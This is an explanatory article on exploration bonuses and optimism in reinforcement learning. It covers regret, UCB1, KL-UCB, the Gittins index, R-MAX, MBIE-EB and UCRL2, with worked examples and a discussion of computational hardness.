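# Optimism in the face of uncertainty: exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning and their computational limits

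## What exploration is and how its cost is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. The agent takes an action, observes a reward and a new situation, and adjusts what it does next. Exploration means taking actions to learn what they lead to. For example, someone who buys lunch near work may know one café well and have never tried the one across the street. The familiar café is the safe choice today, but a person who always goes there will never learn whether the other one is better.

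Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a rule for making such choices. The learner rates each option at the highest value consistent with the data, then takes the option with the highest rating. The rule takes little computation and works well when there are few options. In large problems, the versions that need the least data often require calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly.

A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, so it faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An agent that sees only a small part of its environment makes bad decisions because it knows too little, while one that keeps visiting poorly known parts gives up reward it could have had (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*).

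### Bandits and decision processes

The finite-armed bandit, named after the slot machines called "one-armed bandits", is the simplest formal version of the lunch problem. The agent has $A$ options, called arms, and arm $a$ gives a random reward whose mean $\mu_a$ the agent does not know. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent pulls one arm and sees its reward, but not the rewards the other arms would have given. Pulling an arm does not change any arm's reward distribution.

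In most problems, actions change the situation, and a Markov decision process models this. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the episodic form, which has $S$ states, $A$ actions and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode. At step $h$ the agent observes the state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. After $H$ steps the episode ends and a new one begins. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state at every step. A bandit is the special case with one state and a horizon of one.

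### Values and the Bellman equation

Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect from step $h$ to the end of the episode if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. Some policy is best from every state at once, and a star marks its values. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

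$$Q_h^*(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^*(s'), \qquad V_h^*(s) = \max_a Q_h^*(s,a),$$

with $V_{H+1}^* = 0$, because nothing is left to earn after the last step. In words, the worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the average worth of wherever it leads.

If the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, it can solve the equation by value iteration, which starts at the last step and works backwards. For example, a forager moves between a poor patch and a rich patch, with three steps per episode. Staying in the poor patch gives a reward of 0.2, and staying in the rich patch gives 1. Trying to move from the poor patch to the rich one gives no reward and succeeds half the time. Moving back to the poor patch gives no reward and always succeeds.

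| Step | $Q$(poor, stay) | $Q$(poor, move) | $V$(poor) | $Q$(rich, stay) | $Q$(rich, move) | $V$(rich) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.6 | 3 |

A forager in the poor patch should stay at the last step, since it has no time left to benefit from moving. One step earlier it should move, even though moving gives no immediate reward. An episode that starts in the poor patch is therefore worth 1.3 under the best policy, compared with 0.6 if the forager never moves.

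All of this is planning, and it involves no learning. Exploration becomes a problem when the agent has to discover the numbers by acting.

### Regret and sample complexity

Regret is the reward lost, summed over time, compared with always acting optimally. For a bandit whose best arm has mean $\mu^*$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}),$$

where $a_t$ is the arm pulled in round $t$. For a decision process the sum runs over $K$ episodes, and episode $k$, which starts in state $s_1^k$ and uses policy $\pi_k$, adds $V_1^*(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)$. The forager that never moves loses 0.7 per episode, or 700 after a thousand episodes. Regret that grows in proportion to time like this means that the agent has stopped improving. If regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

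Sample complexity is the number of interactions an agent needs before it can, with high probability, output a policy whose value is within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. Mistakes during learning matter only because they use up interactions. This measure suits an engineer who trains a robot in a simulator and will judge only the trained robot, while regret is the natural measure for a hospital that treats patients as it learns which drug works.

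A good regret bound implies a good sample complexity bound. If regret after $K$ episodes is at most $C\sqrt{K}$, then a policy drawn at random from those the agent used falls short of the best by at most $C/\sqrt{K}$ on average, which is below $\varepsilon$ once $K$ exceeds $C^2/\varepsilon^2$. Osband and Van Roy (2017) point out in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* that the reverse conversion gives a weaker bound. Suppose a method finds a policy with error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ episodes but has no guarantee on its reward during them. Its regret over $K$ episodes is then, up to constants, $n$ from the learning phase plus $K/\sqrt{n}$ from the rest. The total is smallest when $n$ is about $K^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $K^{2/3}$. For a million episodes, $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000, while $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000.

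### Computing time is a separate cost

Neither measure counts the computation the agent does between interactions. An agent could have very low regret and still take impractically long to choose its next action.

A problem can need few samples but a great deal of computation. Suppose each option is a setting of 100 on-off switches, which makes about $10^{30}$ options. The reward is a sum of unknown amounts, positive or negative: one for each switch that is on, and one for each pair of switches that are both on. Without noise, the agent can learn every amount in 5,050 trials by turning on each switch alone and then each pair alone. It then knows the reward of every option but still has to find the best one. For problems of this form, every known method can require a search that grows exponentially with the number of switches. A problem has a statistical-computational gap when few samples are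 enough to solve it but no fast algorithm exists or is known. In the switch problem, the search would be hard even if the agent knew all the amounts from the start. In other problems, choosing an action is easy once the agent knows the optimal values, but learning those values requires a hard search.

"Fast" here has the standard meaning of running in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Value iteration is fast in this sense because it takes about $S^2AH$ operations. With 10 states, 5 actions and a horizon of 20, this is 10,000 operations, whereas trying all $5^{200}$ deterministic policies would be infeasible.

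P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and NP is the class for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes". *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where finding a solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. The switch problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP.

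Hardness proofs about learning usually assume NP ≠ RP, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. An agent in a random environment can guarantee success only with high probability, so the proofs must also rule out randomized algorithms. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems with a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that never outputs a false "yes" and outputs "yes" at least half the time when that is the right answer. Running the algorithm twenty times reduces the chance of missing a "yes" to less than one in a million, so in practice it is as good as an exact one. If NP ≠ RP, some problems in NP have no such algorithm, and therefore no NP-hard problem has one.

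Nobody has proved either P ≠ NP or NP ≠ RP, though most computer scientists believe the first. In November 2026 the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the odds of P ≠ NP at 96%. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption, held that 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of satisfying logical constraints on $n$ variables, takes time exponential in $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, and OpenAI announced a similar result. Hardness results that assume the hypothesis have therefore lost their premise, but those that assume NP ≠ RP are unaffected. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input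 with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Choosing without a measure of uncertainty

The simplest agent is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Chen and colleagues describe how such an agent works in a decision process. It estimates the transition probabilities from all its data, computes the optimal policy for that estimated model, runs that policy for an episode and repeats. It has no reason to visit places it knows little about. Suppose the forager starts every episode in the poor patch and values any untried action at zero. If it stays on its first attempt, it earns 0.2. Staying then looks better than moving, so it never moves. More episodes do not help, because they all produce the same data.

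The usual fix is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the tolerance above) and otherwise acts greedily. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two actions, the stuck forager moves on 5% of steps, and in about one episode in twenty it reaches the rich patch in time to collect something. That is adequate for a problem this small.

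$\varepsilon$-greedy has two weaknesses. First, it never stops experimenting. On a bandit whose two arms have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, an agent that already knows which arm is better still pulls the worse one in 5% of rounds, losing an average of 15 units of reward per thousand rounds. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ over time removes this constant loss, but a good schedule depends on the gaps between the arms, which the agent does not know. The second and worse weakness is that it chooses its experiments at random. If a reward lies behind ten moves in a row that all look unpromising, the agent makes all ten with probability $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion.

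Amin and colleagues call random methods like this undirected, a term from the early 1990s. They call a method directed if it uses what the agent has learned to decide where to explore. Undirected methods treat an action tried ten thousand times the same as an action tried once if their estimates are equal.

### The Bayes-optimal benchmark

In principle, the trade-off has an exact solution. Suppose lunch at the familiar café is worth 0.6, and lunch at the new one is equally likely to be worth 0.9 every day or 0.1 every day, so one visit reveals which. A first visit to the new café is worth 0.5 on average, so a greedy customer never tries it. But a customer with $T$ lunches left who tries it once and then goes to whichever café is better expects a total of $0.5 + 0.75(T-1)$, compared with $0.6T$ for never trying it. Trying the new café gives the higher expected total whenever at least two lunches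 remain. With ten left, it raises the expected total from 6 to 7.25.

The Bayes-optimal policy extends this calculation to any problem. The agent begins with a prior, a probability for each way the world might be, and updates it after every observation. It then plans by value iteration, treating its beliefs as part of the state. The plan includes the value of information because it accounts for how each action might change later decisions.

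The exact solution is hard to compute because there are so many possible beliefs. For arms that pay either 0 or 1, a belief can be summarized by a record of how many successes and failures each arm has had. Over 100 pulls, there are about 4.6 million possible records for two arms and about $3 \times 10^{22}$ for ten. John Gittins showed that a separate calculation for each arm is enough when the arms are independent and rewards are discounted over an endless future. General decision processes have no such shortcut, and their records must include a count for every combination of state, action and next state. Osband and Van Roy consider the exact solution intractable for all but the simplest toy problems, and warn that direct approximations to it can fail very badly.

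An optimistic agent skips planning over beliefs. In the café example, it rates the new café at 0.9, the most it could still be worth, and tries it once. This is also the Bayes-optimal choice except on the last day, when the optimistic agent still tries the new café and loses 0.1 in expected value, even though it can never use what it learns.

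## Optimism in finite-armed bandits

The café customer could rate the new café at 0.9 because it had only two possible values and one visit would reveal which was right. Most rewards are noisy. A slot machine that has paid out on 4 of 10 pulls may pay out 40% of the time in the long run, or it may pay out 60% of the time and have had bad luck. No number of pulls rules out 60%, so an optimistic agent has to choose a confidence level and work out how high the mean could be at that level. This upper confidence bound is the arm's average reward so far plus an exploration bonus that covers the likely error in that average.

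### Where the idea came from

In 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins proposed a rule for two arms. The agent pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far, except in certain rounds, fixed in advance, when it pulls one arm or the other regardless of the averages. If these forced rounds never stop but become rare enough, the average reward per round approaches that of the better arm. But the best schedule for the forced rounds depends on the unknown reward distributions.

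In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) use the observed rewards to decide when to explore. Their agent tracks the leader, which is the arm with the highest average reward among those it has pulled often. Each round, it also considers one arm, cycling through them in turn. It pulls that arm if the arm's upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's average, and otherwise pulls the leader. Chen and colleagues credit the optimism principle to this paper, although its agent does not always pull the arm with the highest bound. Two years later, Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* introduced that rule, and its simulations showed that such rules also do well over a moderate number of rounds.

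Agrawal (1995), in *Sample mean based index policies*, made the bounds easier to compute by basing them only on each arm's average reward. Chan (2020) notes in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that Agrawal's agent also does not need to know the number of rounds in advance.

In computer science, Leslie Kaelbling's interval estimation method of 1993 also chose the action with the highest upper bound. Kaelbling explains in *Associative Reinforcement Learning* that an action's bound might be high either because the agent has little information about the action or because it has good evidence that the action yields high reward. The method had no regret guarantee. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the techniques without formal justification but report that it works very well in experiments.

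*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) introduced UCB1, the best-known optimistic algorithm for finite-armed bandits. Earlier guarantees applied only in the limit of many rounds, and the strongest of them assumed a known family of reward distributions. UCB1's guarantee holds after any number of rounds and for any rewards between 0 and 1.

### The UCB1 index

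The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. If an arm has true mean $\mu$ and its average over $n$ pulls is $\hat\mu$, then for any $c > 0$

$$\Pr(\hat\mu \le \mu - c) \le e^{-2nc^2},$$

and the same limit applies to an average that is too high by $c$. For example, an average over 100 pulls falls 0.2 or more below the true mean with probability at most $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%.

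To get a bonus from this, choose an acceptable probability of failure and solve for $c$. UCB1 uses $t^{-4}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far. Setting $e^{-2nc^2} = t^{-4}$ gives $2nc^2 = 4 \ln t$, so $c = \sqrt{2 \ln t / n}$. The agent pulls every arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest index,

$$\text{index}_a = \hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of times it has pulled arm $a$.

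The power of four makes the failure probabilities small enough to have a finite sum over all rounds. The number of times the agent has pulled an arm depends on the rewards it saw, so the proof has to cover every number of pulls the arm could have had. When comparing a worse arm with the best one, there are at most $t^2$ combinations of pull counts, and in each combination either arm's average could be misleading. The total probability of failure in round $t$ is therefore at most $2t^2 \times t^{-4} = 2/t^2$. These bounds sum to $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3, so the expected number of pulls of each worse arm caused by misleading averages is at most 3.3, however long the agent runs.

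Here is the calculation for two arms after 100 rounds, when $2 \ln t$ is about 9.21:

| Arm | Pulls | Average | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.6 | $\sqrt{9.21/90} \approx 0.32$ | 0.92 |
| B | 10 | 0.4 | $\sqrt{9.21/10} \approx 0.96$ | 1.36 |

The agent pulls B, even though A has the higher average. B's index is above 1, the highest possible reward, because the bound is very loose when an arm has few pulls. Capping the index at 1 would not change the choice. If both averages stayed the same, the agent would pull B 25 times in a row. By then both indices would be about 0.93, with A's slightly higher, so the agent would return to A.

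### Why the highest bound is a good choice

The case for the rule rests on three premises:

1. The bounds hold, meaning that every arm's average is within its bonus of the true mean.
2. The agent pulls the arm with the highest index.
3. Pulling an arm shrinks its bonus.

Suppose the agent pulls arm $a$, and let $c_a$ be the arm's bonus. Because the bounds hold, the index of the best arm is at least its true mean $\mu^*$. The index of arm $a$ is at least as high as that, since the agent chose it. And because the bounds hold for arm $a$ too, its average is at most $\mu_a + c_a$. Putting these together:

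$$\mu^* \le \hat\mu_a + c_a \le \mu_a + 2c_a.$$

The gap $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$ is therefore at most twice the arm's bonus. A pull can add a lot of regret only while that bonus is large, and each pull shrinks it. This argument uses only what a pull reveals about the arm itself, and optimism can be a poor rule in bandits where pulling one arm also gives information about others.

The regret bound follows by putting in the UCB1 bonus. If $\Delta_a \le 2\sqrt{2 \ln t / n_a}$, then $n_a \le 8 \ln t / \Delta_a^2$. Once the agent has pulled a worse arm more often than that, it will not pull it again unless a bound fails or $\ln t$ grows enough to allow another pull. Each pull costs $\Delta_a$, so the arm costs at most about $8 \ln T / \Delta_a$ over $T$ rounds. Adding the expected cost of failures and of rounding up gives the theorem that Auer and colleagues proved:

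$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] \le \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a > 0} \frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta_a} + \left(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_a \Delta_a.$$

For two arms with means of 0.6 and 0.4, the UCB1 bound on expected regret is 369 after 10,000 rounds and 553 after a million. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that has already identified the better arm has an expected regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, which is less than the UCB1 bound, but 10,000 over a million.

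The bound grows without limit as the gap shrinks, although nearly equal arms can add very little regret. Chen and colleagues handle this by choosing a threshold $d$. Arms with gaps below $d$ add at most $dT$ regret in total, however often the agent pulls them, and each of the others adds at most about $8 \ln T / d$. With $A$ arms, the best choice of $d$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{AT \ln T}$ for any set of gaps. No algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor.

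### When the bonus is too small

If the bonus is too small, the bounds do not hold. This does the most harm when the best arm's index falls below its true mean, because the agent may then stop pulling that arm, and without new data it cannot correct the mistake.

Interval estimation with a fixed confidence level can abandon the best arm forever. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, with no reward otherwise, and the agent uses Kaelbling's formula with 95% intervals. If the better arm gives no reward on its first four pulls, which happens 2.6% of the time, its upper bound drops to 0.49. The other arm's bound settles near 0.5, so the agent may never return to the better arm. A higher confidence level makes this rarer, but at any fixed level it can still happen, so expected regret grows linearly with time. UCB1 prevents this with its $\ln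 t$ term, which slowly raises an arm's bonus while the agent ignores it, so the agent always returns eventually.

A bonus that is too large is safer than one that is too small, but it wastes pulls on worse arms. Doubling the bonus quadruples the argument's upper bound on the number of pulls of each worse arm. When Auer and colleagues tuned the parameters of their algorithms on arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8, settings that were too small made regret grow linearly, while settings that were too large kept it logarithmic but with a larger constant.

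They then compared several algorithms on seven bandits with two or ten arms, averaging 100 runs of 100,000 rounds each. UCB1-Tuned, which gives a smaller bonus to arms whose rewards vary little, did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all the experiments, although they could not prove a regret bound for it. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent whose $\varepsilon$ shrank over time performed best on most of the bandits, but only after they had tuned it separately for each one. With poor tuning, its performance usually degraded quickly. UCB1-Tuned came close in most cases without such tuning. In bandits this small, the practical advantage of optimism is that it works without knowing the gaps, but a well-tuned random method can match or beat it.

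### The least regret any rule can have

Lai and Robbins also proved that logarithmic regret is unavoidable. Their lower bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, against a wrong hypothesis. If rewards come from distribution $p$, the divergence of $p$ from $q$ is the average of $\ln(p(x)/q(x))$ over rewards $x$ drawn from $p$. For arms that pay either 0 or 1, with means $p$ and $q$, it is

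$$\mathrm{kl}(p, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The theorem applies to any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ on every bandit in the family. This condition excludes rules such as "always pull arm 1", which has no regret when arm 1 happens to be the best. For all the rules that qualify, and for arms that pay 0 or 1,

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a > 0} \frac{\Delta_a}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a, \mu^*)}.$$

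The proof of Lai and Robbins compares the real bandit with an altered one, in which a suboptimal arm $a$ is made slightly better than the real best arm and everything else stays the same. A good rule must pull arm $a$ in nearly every round of the altered bandit, so the probability that it pulls the arm only a few times there is roughly $1/T$. Only pulls of arm $a$ can distinguish the two bandits. After $n$ pulls, the rewards are typically about $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}}$ times as likely in the real bandit as in the altered one. If $n$ is less than $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}$, this factor is less than $T$, which is too small to offset a probability of $1/T$, so the rule is also unlikely to pull arm $a$ so few times in the real bandit.

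For arms with means of 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.081, so a good rule must eventually pull the worse arm at least about $12 \ln T$ times. The upper bound from the UCB1 argument is $200 \ln T$, about 16 times as large. The gap can be much larger when rewards are rare. If two advertisements get clicks from 1% and 2% of viewers, the lower bound is about $321 \ln T$ showings of the worse advertisement, while the UCB1 upper bound is $80{,}000 \ln T$, about 250 times as many.

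### KL-UCB

KL-UCB closes this gap by using the divergence in the confidence bound itself. Leaving out a small correction that some versions include, the index of an arm that pays 0 or 1 is the highest mean $q$ that satisfies

$$n_a\, \mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_a, q) \le \ln t.$$

The index is the highest mean against which the agent has not yet gathered $\ln t$ units of evidence. For the two arms in the table, it is 0.75 for A and 0.83 for B. The agent still pulls B, but both indices are now possible values of a mean.

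As long as the best arm's index is at least $\mu^*$, the agent pulls a worse arm only while that arm's index is also at least $\mu^*$, which requires $n_a\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_a, \mu^*)$ to be at most $\ln t$. Once the arm's average is close to its true mean, this limits the number of pulls to about $\ln t/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a, \mu^*)$, the Lai–Robbins minimum.

The improvement over UCB1 has two parts. The first, a factor of 16, does not depend on the shape of the reward distribution. UCB1 makes its bonus twice as wide as it needs to be in the long run, and its proof also allows for the worse arm's average being too high by a full bonus. Each multiplies the number of pulls by four. Auer and colleagues removed nearly all of this factor with UCB2, a more complicated algorithm that pulls arms in progressively longer blocks. The second part comes from replacing Hoeffding's inequality, which treats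 every arm's rewards as if they varied as much as the flips of a fair coin. Clicks on an advertisement with a 1% click rate vary far less, so for the two advertisements the replacement gives another factor of about 16.

Chan traces KL-UCB, which Cappé and colleagues analysed in 2013, to Lai's 1987 rule. Lai's rule and Agrawal's already achieved the minimum regret, in the limit of many rounds, for certain families of distributions, including those with rewards of only 0 or 1. KL-UCB also has a guarantee for any finite number of rounds. A more general version achieves the corresponding minimum for any rewards between 0 and 1, but must solve a numerical optimisation problem for each arm.

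### Optimistic initial values

Kaelbling and colleagues use the phrase "optimism in the face of uncertainty" for a simpler method. The agent acts greedily but starts with a very high reward estimate for every arm, so it gives up on an arm only after strong negative evidence. For example, it can include five imaginary pulls, each with a reward of 1, in every arm's average.

Optimism from imaginary pulls fades faster than a confidence bonus. With $k$ imaginary pulls of reward 1, an arm's estimate exceeds its observed average $\hat\mu$ by $k(1-\hat\mu)/(k+n)$ after $n$ real pulls. This excess shrinks like $1/n$, while the likely error in the average shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the excess eventually becomes smaller than the error. It also does not grow while the agent pulls other arms.

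Suppose one arm always pays 0.5, another pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, and the agent credits each with five imaginary pulls that paid 1. There is a 1% chance that the better arm pays nothing on its first five real pulls, which lowers its estimate to 0.5. The steady arm's estimate always stays above 0.5, so the agent never tries the better arm again and loses an average of 0.1 in every later round. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge this danger and note that it can be made arbitrarily small. Here that would take more imaginary pulls, and the agent would then spend longer on bad arms at the start.

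### The Gittins index

An agent using the Gittins index also computes a number for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest. Unlike an upper confidence bound, the index combines the arm's expected reward with the value of what the agent would learn by pulling it. It depends on a prior and a discount factor $\gamma$, neither of which UCB1 uses. The discount factor makes a reward one round later worth $\gamma$ times as much.

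The new café, which is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1, shows the difference. Its optimistic index is 0.9 before the first visit. Its Gittins index is the value that a familiar café would need to have for the customer to be indifferent between the two. If the customer tries the new café once and then goes to whichever is better, this value is

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.05\gamma}{1 - 0.5\gamma}.$$

For a customer who cares only about today's lunch, the Gittins index is 0.5, the average of the two possible values. It rises to 0.63 when $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.83 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and it approaches the optimistic value of 0.9 only as the customer's patience grows without limit ($\gamma \to 1$).

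A customer with $\gamma = 0.3$ gives the new café an index of 0.57 and never leaves a familiar café worth 0.6. This is optimal for someone who discounts the future that heavily, even though the undiscounted regret grows forever if the new café is worth 0.9. UCB1 keeps regret logarithmic but does not maximise expected reward for any particular prior. The Gittins index is also harder to compute and extend than UCB1. In 1996, Kaelbling and colleagues described looking it up in published tables for certain discount factors and wrote that nobody had found an equivalent for problems with delayed rewards.

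### The computing cost

UCB1 needs very little computation. It stores each arm's total reward and number of pulls. In each round, it adds a bonus to each arm's average reward to get an index, then pulls the arm with the highest index. With 1,000 arms, this takes a few thousand arithmetic operations per round. KL-UCB has to search for each index, but when rewards are 0 or 1, it can find the index to within a millionth by halving an interval twenty times.

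Auer and colleagues describe the earlier Lai–Robbins bounds as generally hard to compute because they depend on the full sequence of rewards from an arm. This is less of a problem for arms whose rewards are 0 or 1, where the bounds need only the average reward. For one heavier-tailed distribution, however, the agent uses the median and has to store every reward it has seen.

Each round requires this little computation only when there are few enough arms to list. In the problem with 100 switches, an agent could not try each option once, let alone compute an index for each in every round. Treating each policy of a decision process as an arm fails for the same reason, since even a small process has far too many policies to list. In a linear bandit, where the expected reward is a linear function of an option's features, the agent can learn about many options from a few trials, but finding the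 option with the highest bound can be a hard optimisation problem.

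## Exploration bonuses in small Markov decision processes

A small Markov decision process has too many policies to list but few state-action pairs, so an agent can store a count and a bonus for each pair and use value iteration to compute a plan from them. Researchers call such a process tabular because a table with one entry per pair fits easily in memory.

### Why a bonus has to travel backwards

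An agent in a bandit can try a poorly known arm right away, but in a Markov decision process the poorly known action may be many steps away, and the steps leading to it may look bad. A bonus for that action helps only if it also raises the estimated value of those earlier steps.

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) show this in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* with a game on an $N \times N$ grid. A boat starts in the top-left corner, and each step takes it down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom-right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of $1$, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$. A single move left puts the chest out of reach for that episode, so the diagonal cells form a chain of $N$ states in which the agent must always move right to reach it. Each of these moves has a reward of $-0.01/N$. The agent must also learn which of its two actions moves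 the boat right in each cell, because this differs from cell to cell.

An agent that acts at random opens the chest with probability $2^{-N}$ per episode. With $N = 20$, this takes 1,048,576 episodes on average. An optimistic agent needs at most about 20, because it assumes that the chest holds treasure and moves right wherever it has learned how. It therefore learns the way through at least one more cell in each episode.

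A bonus that affects only the choice in the current cell would not be enough. Once the agent knows what both actions do in the first cell, it has nothing left to learn there, and moving right carries a penalty of 0.0005. Osband and colleagues call such exploration myopic and find that it is unlikely ever to solve the game. Value iteration fixes this. Suppose the agent knows the whole route but has never opened the chest, so it values the chest at 1. Moving right is then worth 0.9995 in the last cell, 0.9990 in the one before, and so on back to 0.99 in the first. Moving left is worth 0, so the agent moves right until it reaches the chest. If it finds a bomb, the same calculation then keeps it away.

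### Sutton's bonus for neglected actions

In 1990 Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described a bonus that planning carries backwards in this way. Sutton's agent learns a model of its world. After each real step, it also takes ten imagined steps in the model and learns from those too. Every step, real or imagined, updates an action value by

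$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau(s,a)} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right),$$

where $\tau(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried action $a$ in state $s$, $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $\kappa$ sets the size of the bonus. The agent can also imagine actions it has never tried, which lets their bonuses spread to other states.

Sutton tested the bonus in mazes that changed. In one, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the old route stayed open, and only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut. In another, a barrier blocked the short route after 1,000 steps, and the agents with and without the bonus both found the longer route.

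The bonus grows with the time since an action was last tried, whereas the UCB1 bonus mainly shrinks with the number of tries, so Sutton's agent never stops exploring. In a one-state problem, it retries an action that is worse by $g$ whenever $\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$ exceeds $g$, about every $g^2/\kappa^2$ steps. Retrying is useful if the world may change. In a fixed world it makes regret grow linearly, and Sutton noted that his agent would eventually do worse than an agent without the bonus.

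### E3 and R-MAX

Sutton's bonus came with no guarantee. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gave the first algorithm that provably comes close to the best possible reward in a polynomial number of steps. Their algorithm, E3, separates exploring from exploiting and does not use optimism. The agent gathers information for as long as it can do so efficiently, then computes the best policy for its learned model and follows it.

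R-MAX makes no such explicit choice. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, have the agent always follow the best plan for a partly fictitious model:

- A pair that the agent has tried often enough is "known", and the model uses its observed reward and transition frequencies.
- Every other pair pays the maximum reward, $R_{\max}$, and leads to an imaginary state that pays $R_{\max}$ forever.

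The proof considers two cases. If the plan is unlikely to reach an unknown pair, the model is accurate wherever the agent is likely to go, so the plan is close to optimal. Otherwise the agent has a good chance of learning about an unknown pair, and the number of pairs is finite. The required number of steps is polynomial in the number of states and actions, the desired accuracy, and the time $T$ that the best policy needs for its average reward to settle.

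Brafman and Tennenholtz made the choice implicit because their algorithm also covers games against an opponent, who might be able to block a deliberate attempt to explore. They also presented the result as the first formal justification for an optimistic bias that many earlier algorithms had used as a rule of thumb.

A polynomial bound can still be impractically large. In the proof, a state-action pair becomes known after at least $(4STR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$ tries. With 10 states, $T = 20$, a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, each pair needs at least 512 billion tries. A usable version needs a much smaller threshold, which gives up the guarantee. Rao and Whiteson, who proposed a variant called V-MAX, reported that R-MAX performs poorly in practice because its early exploration within each state is random. R-MAX assigns the same value to all unknown actions in a state, regardless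 of what the agent has already observed about them.

### MBIE-EB

Strehl and Littman's MBIE-EB, from 2008, replaces the threshold with a bonus that shrinks gradually. The name stands for "model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus", and the method extends Kaelbling's interval estimation from bandits to decision processes. The agent solves

$$Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}} + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

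where $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the observed average reward and transition frequencies, $n(s,a)$ is the number of tries, and $\beta$ depends on the confidence level. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus is 1 after one try, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. Data affect the plan from the first try.

This form of bonus is easy to reuse because it only requires ordinary planning with altered rewards. Deep reinforcement learning later adopted it, replacing $n$ with an estimated "pseudo-count". However, $\beta$ is hard to choose. Rao and Whiteson say that the MBIE approach needs careful tuning and has weaker sample complexity bounds than R-MAX.

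### UCRL2

UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, builds optimism into the model instead of adding a bonus. For every state-action pair, the agent keeps a confidence set of rewards and transition probabilities that are plausible given its data. It then looks for the policy and the model within these sets that together give the highest reward.

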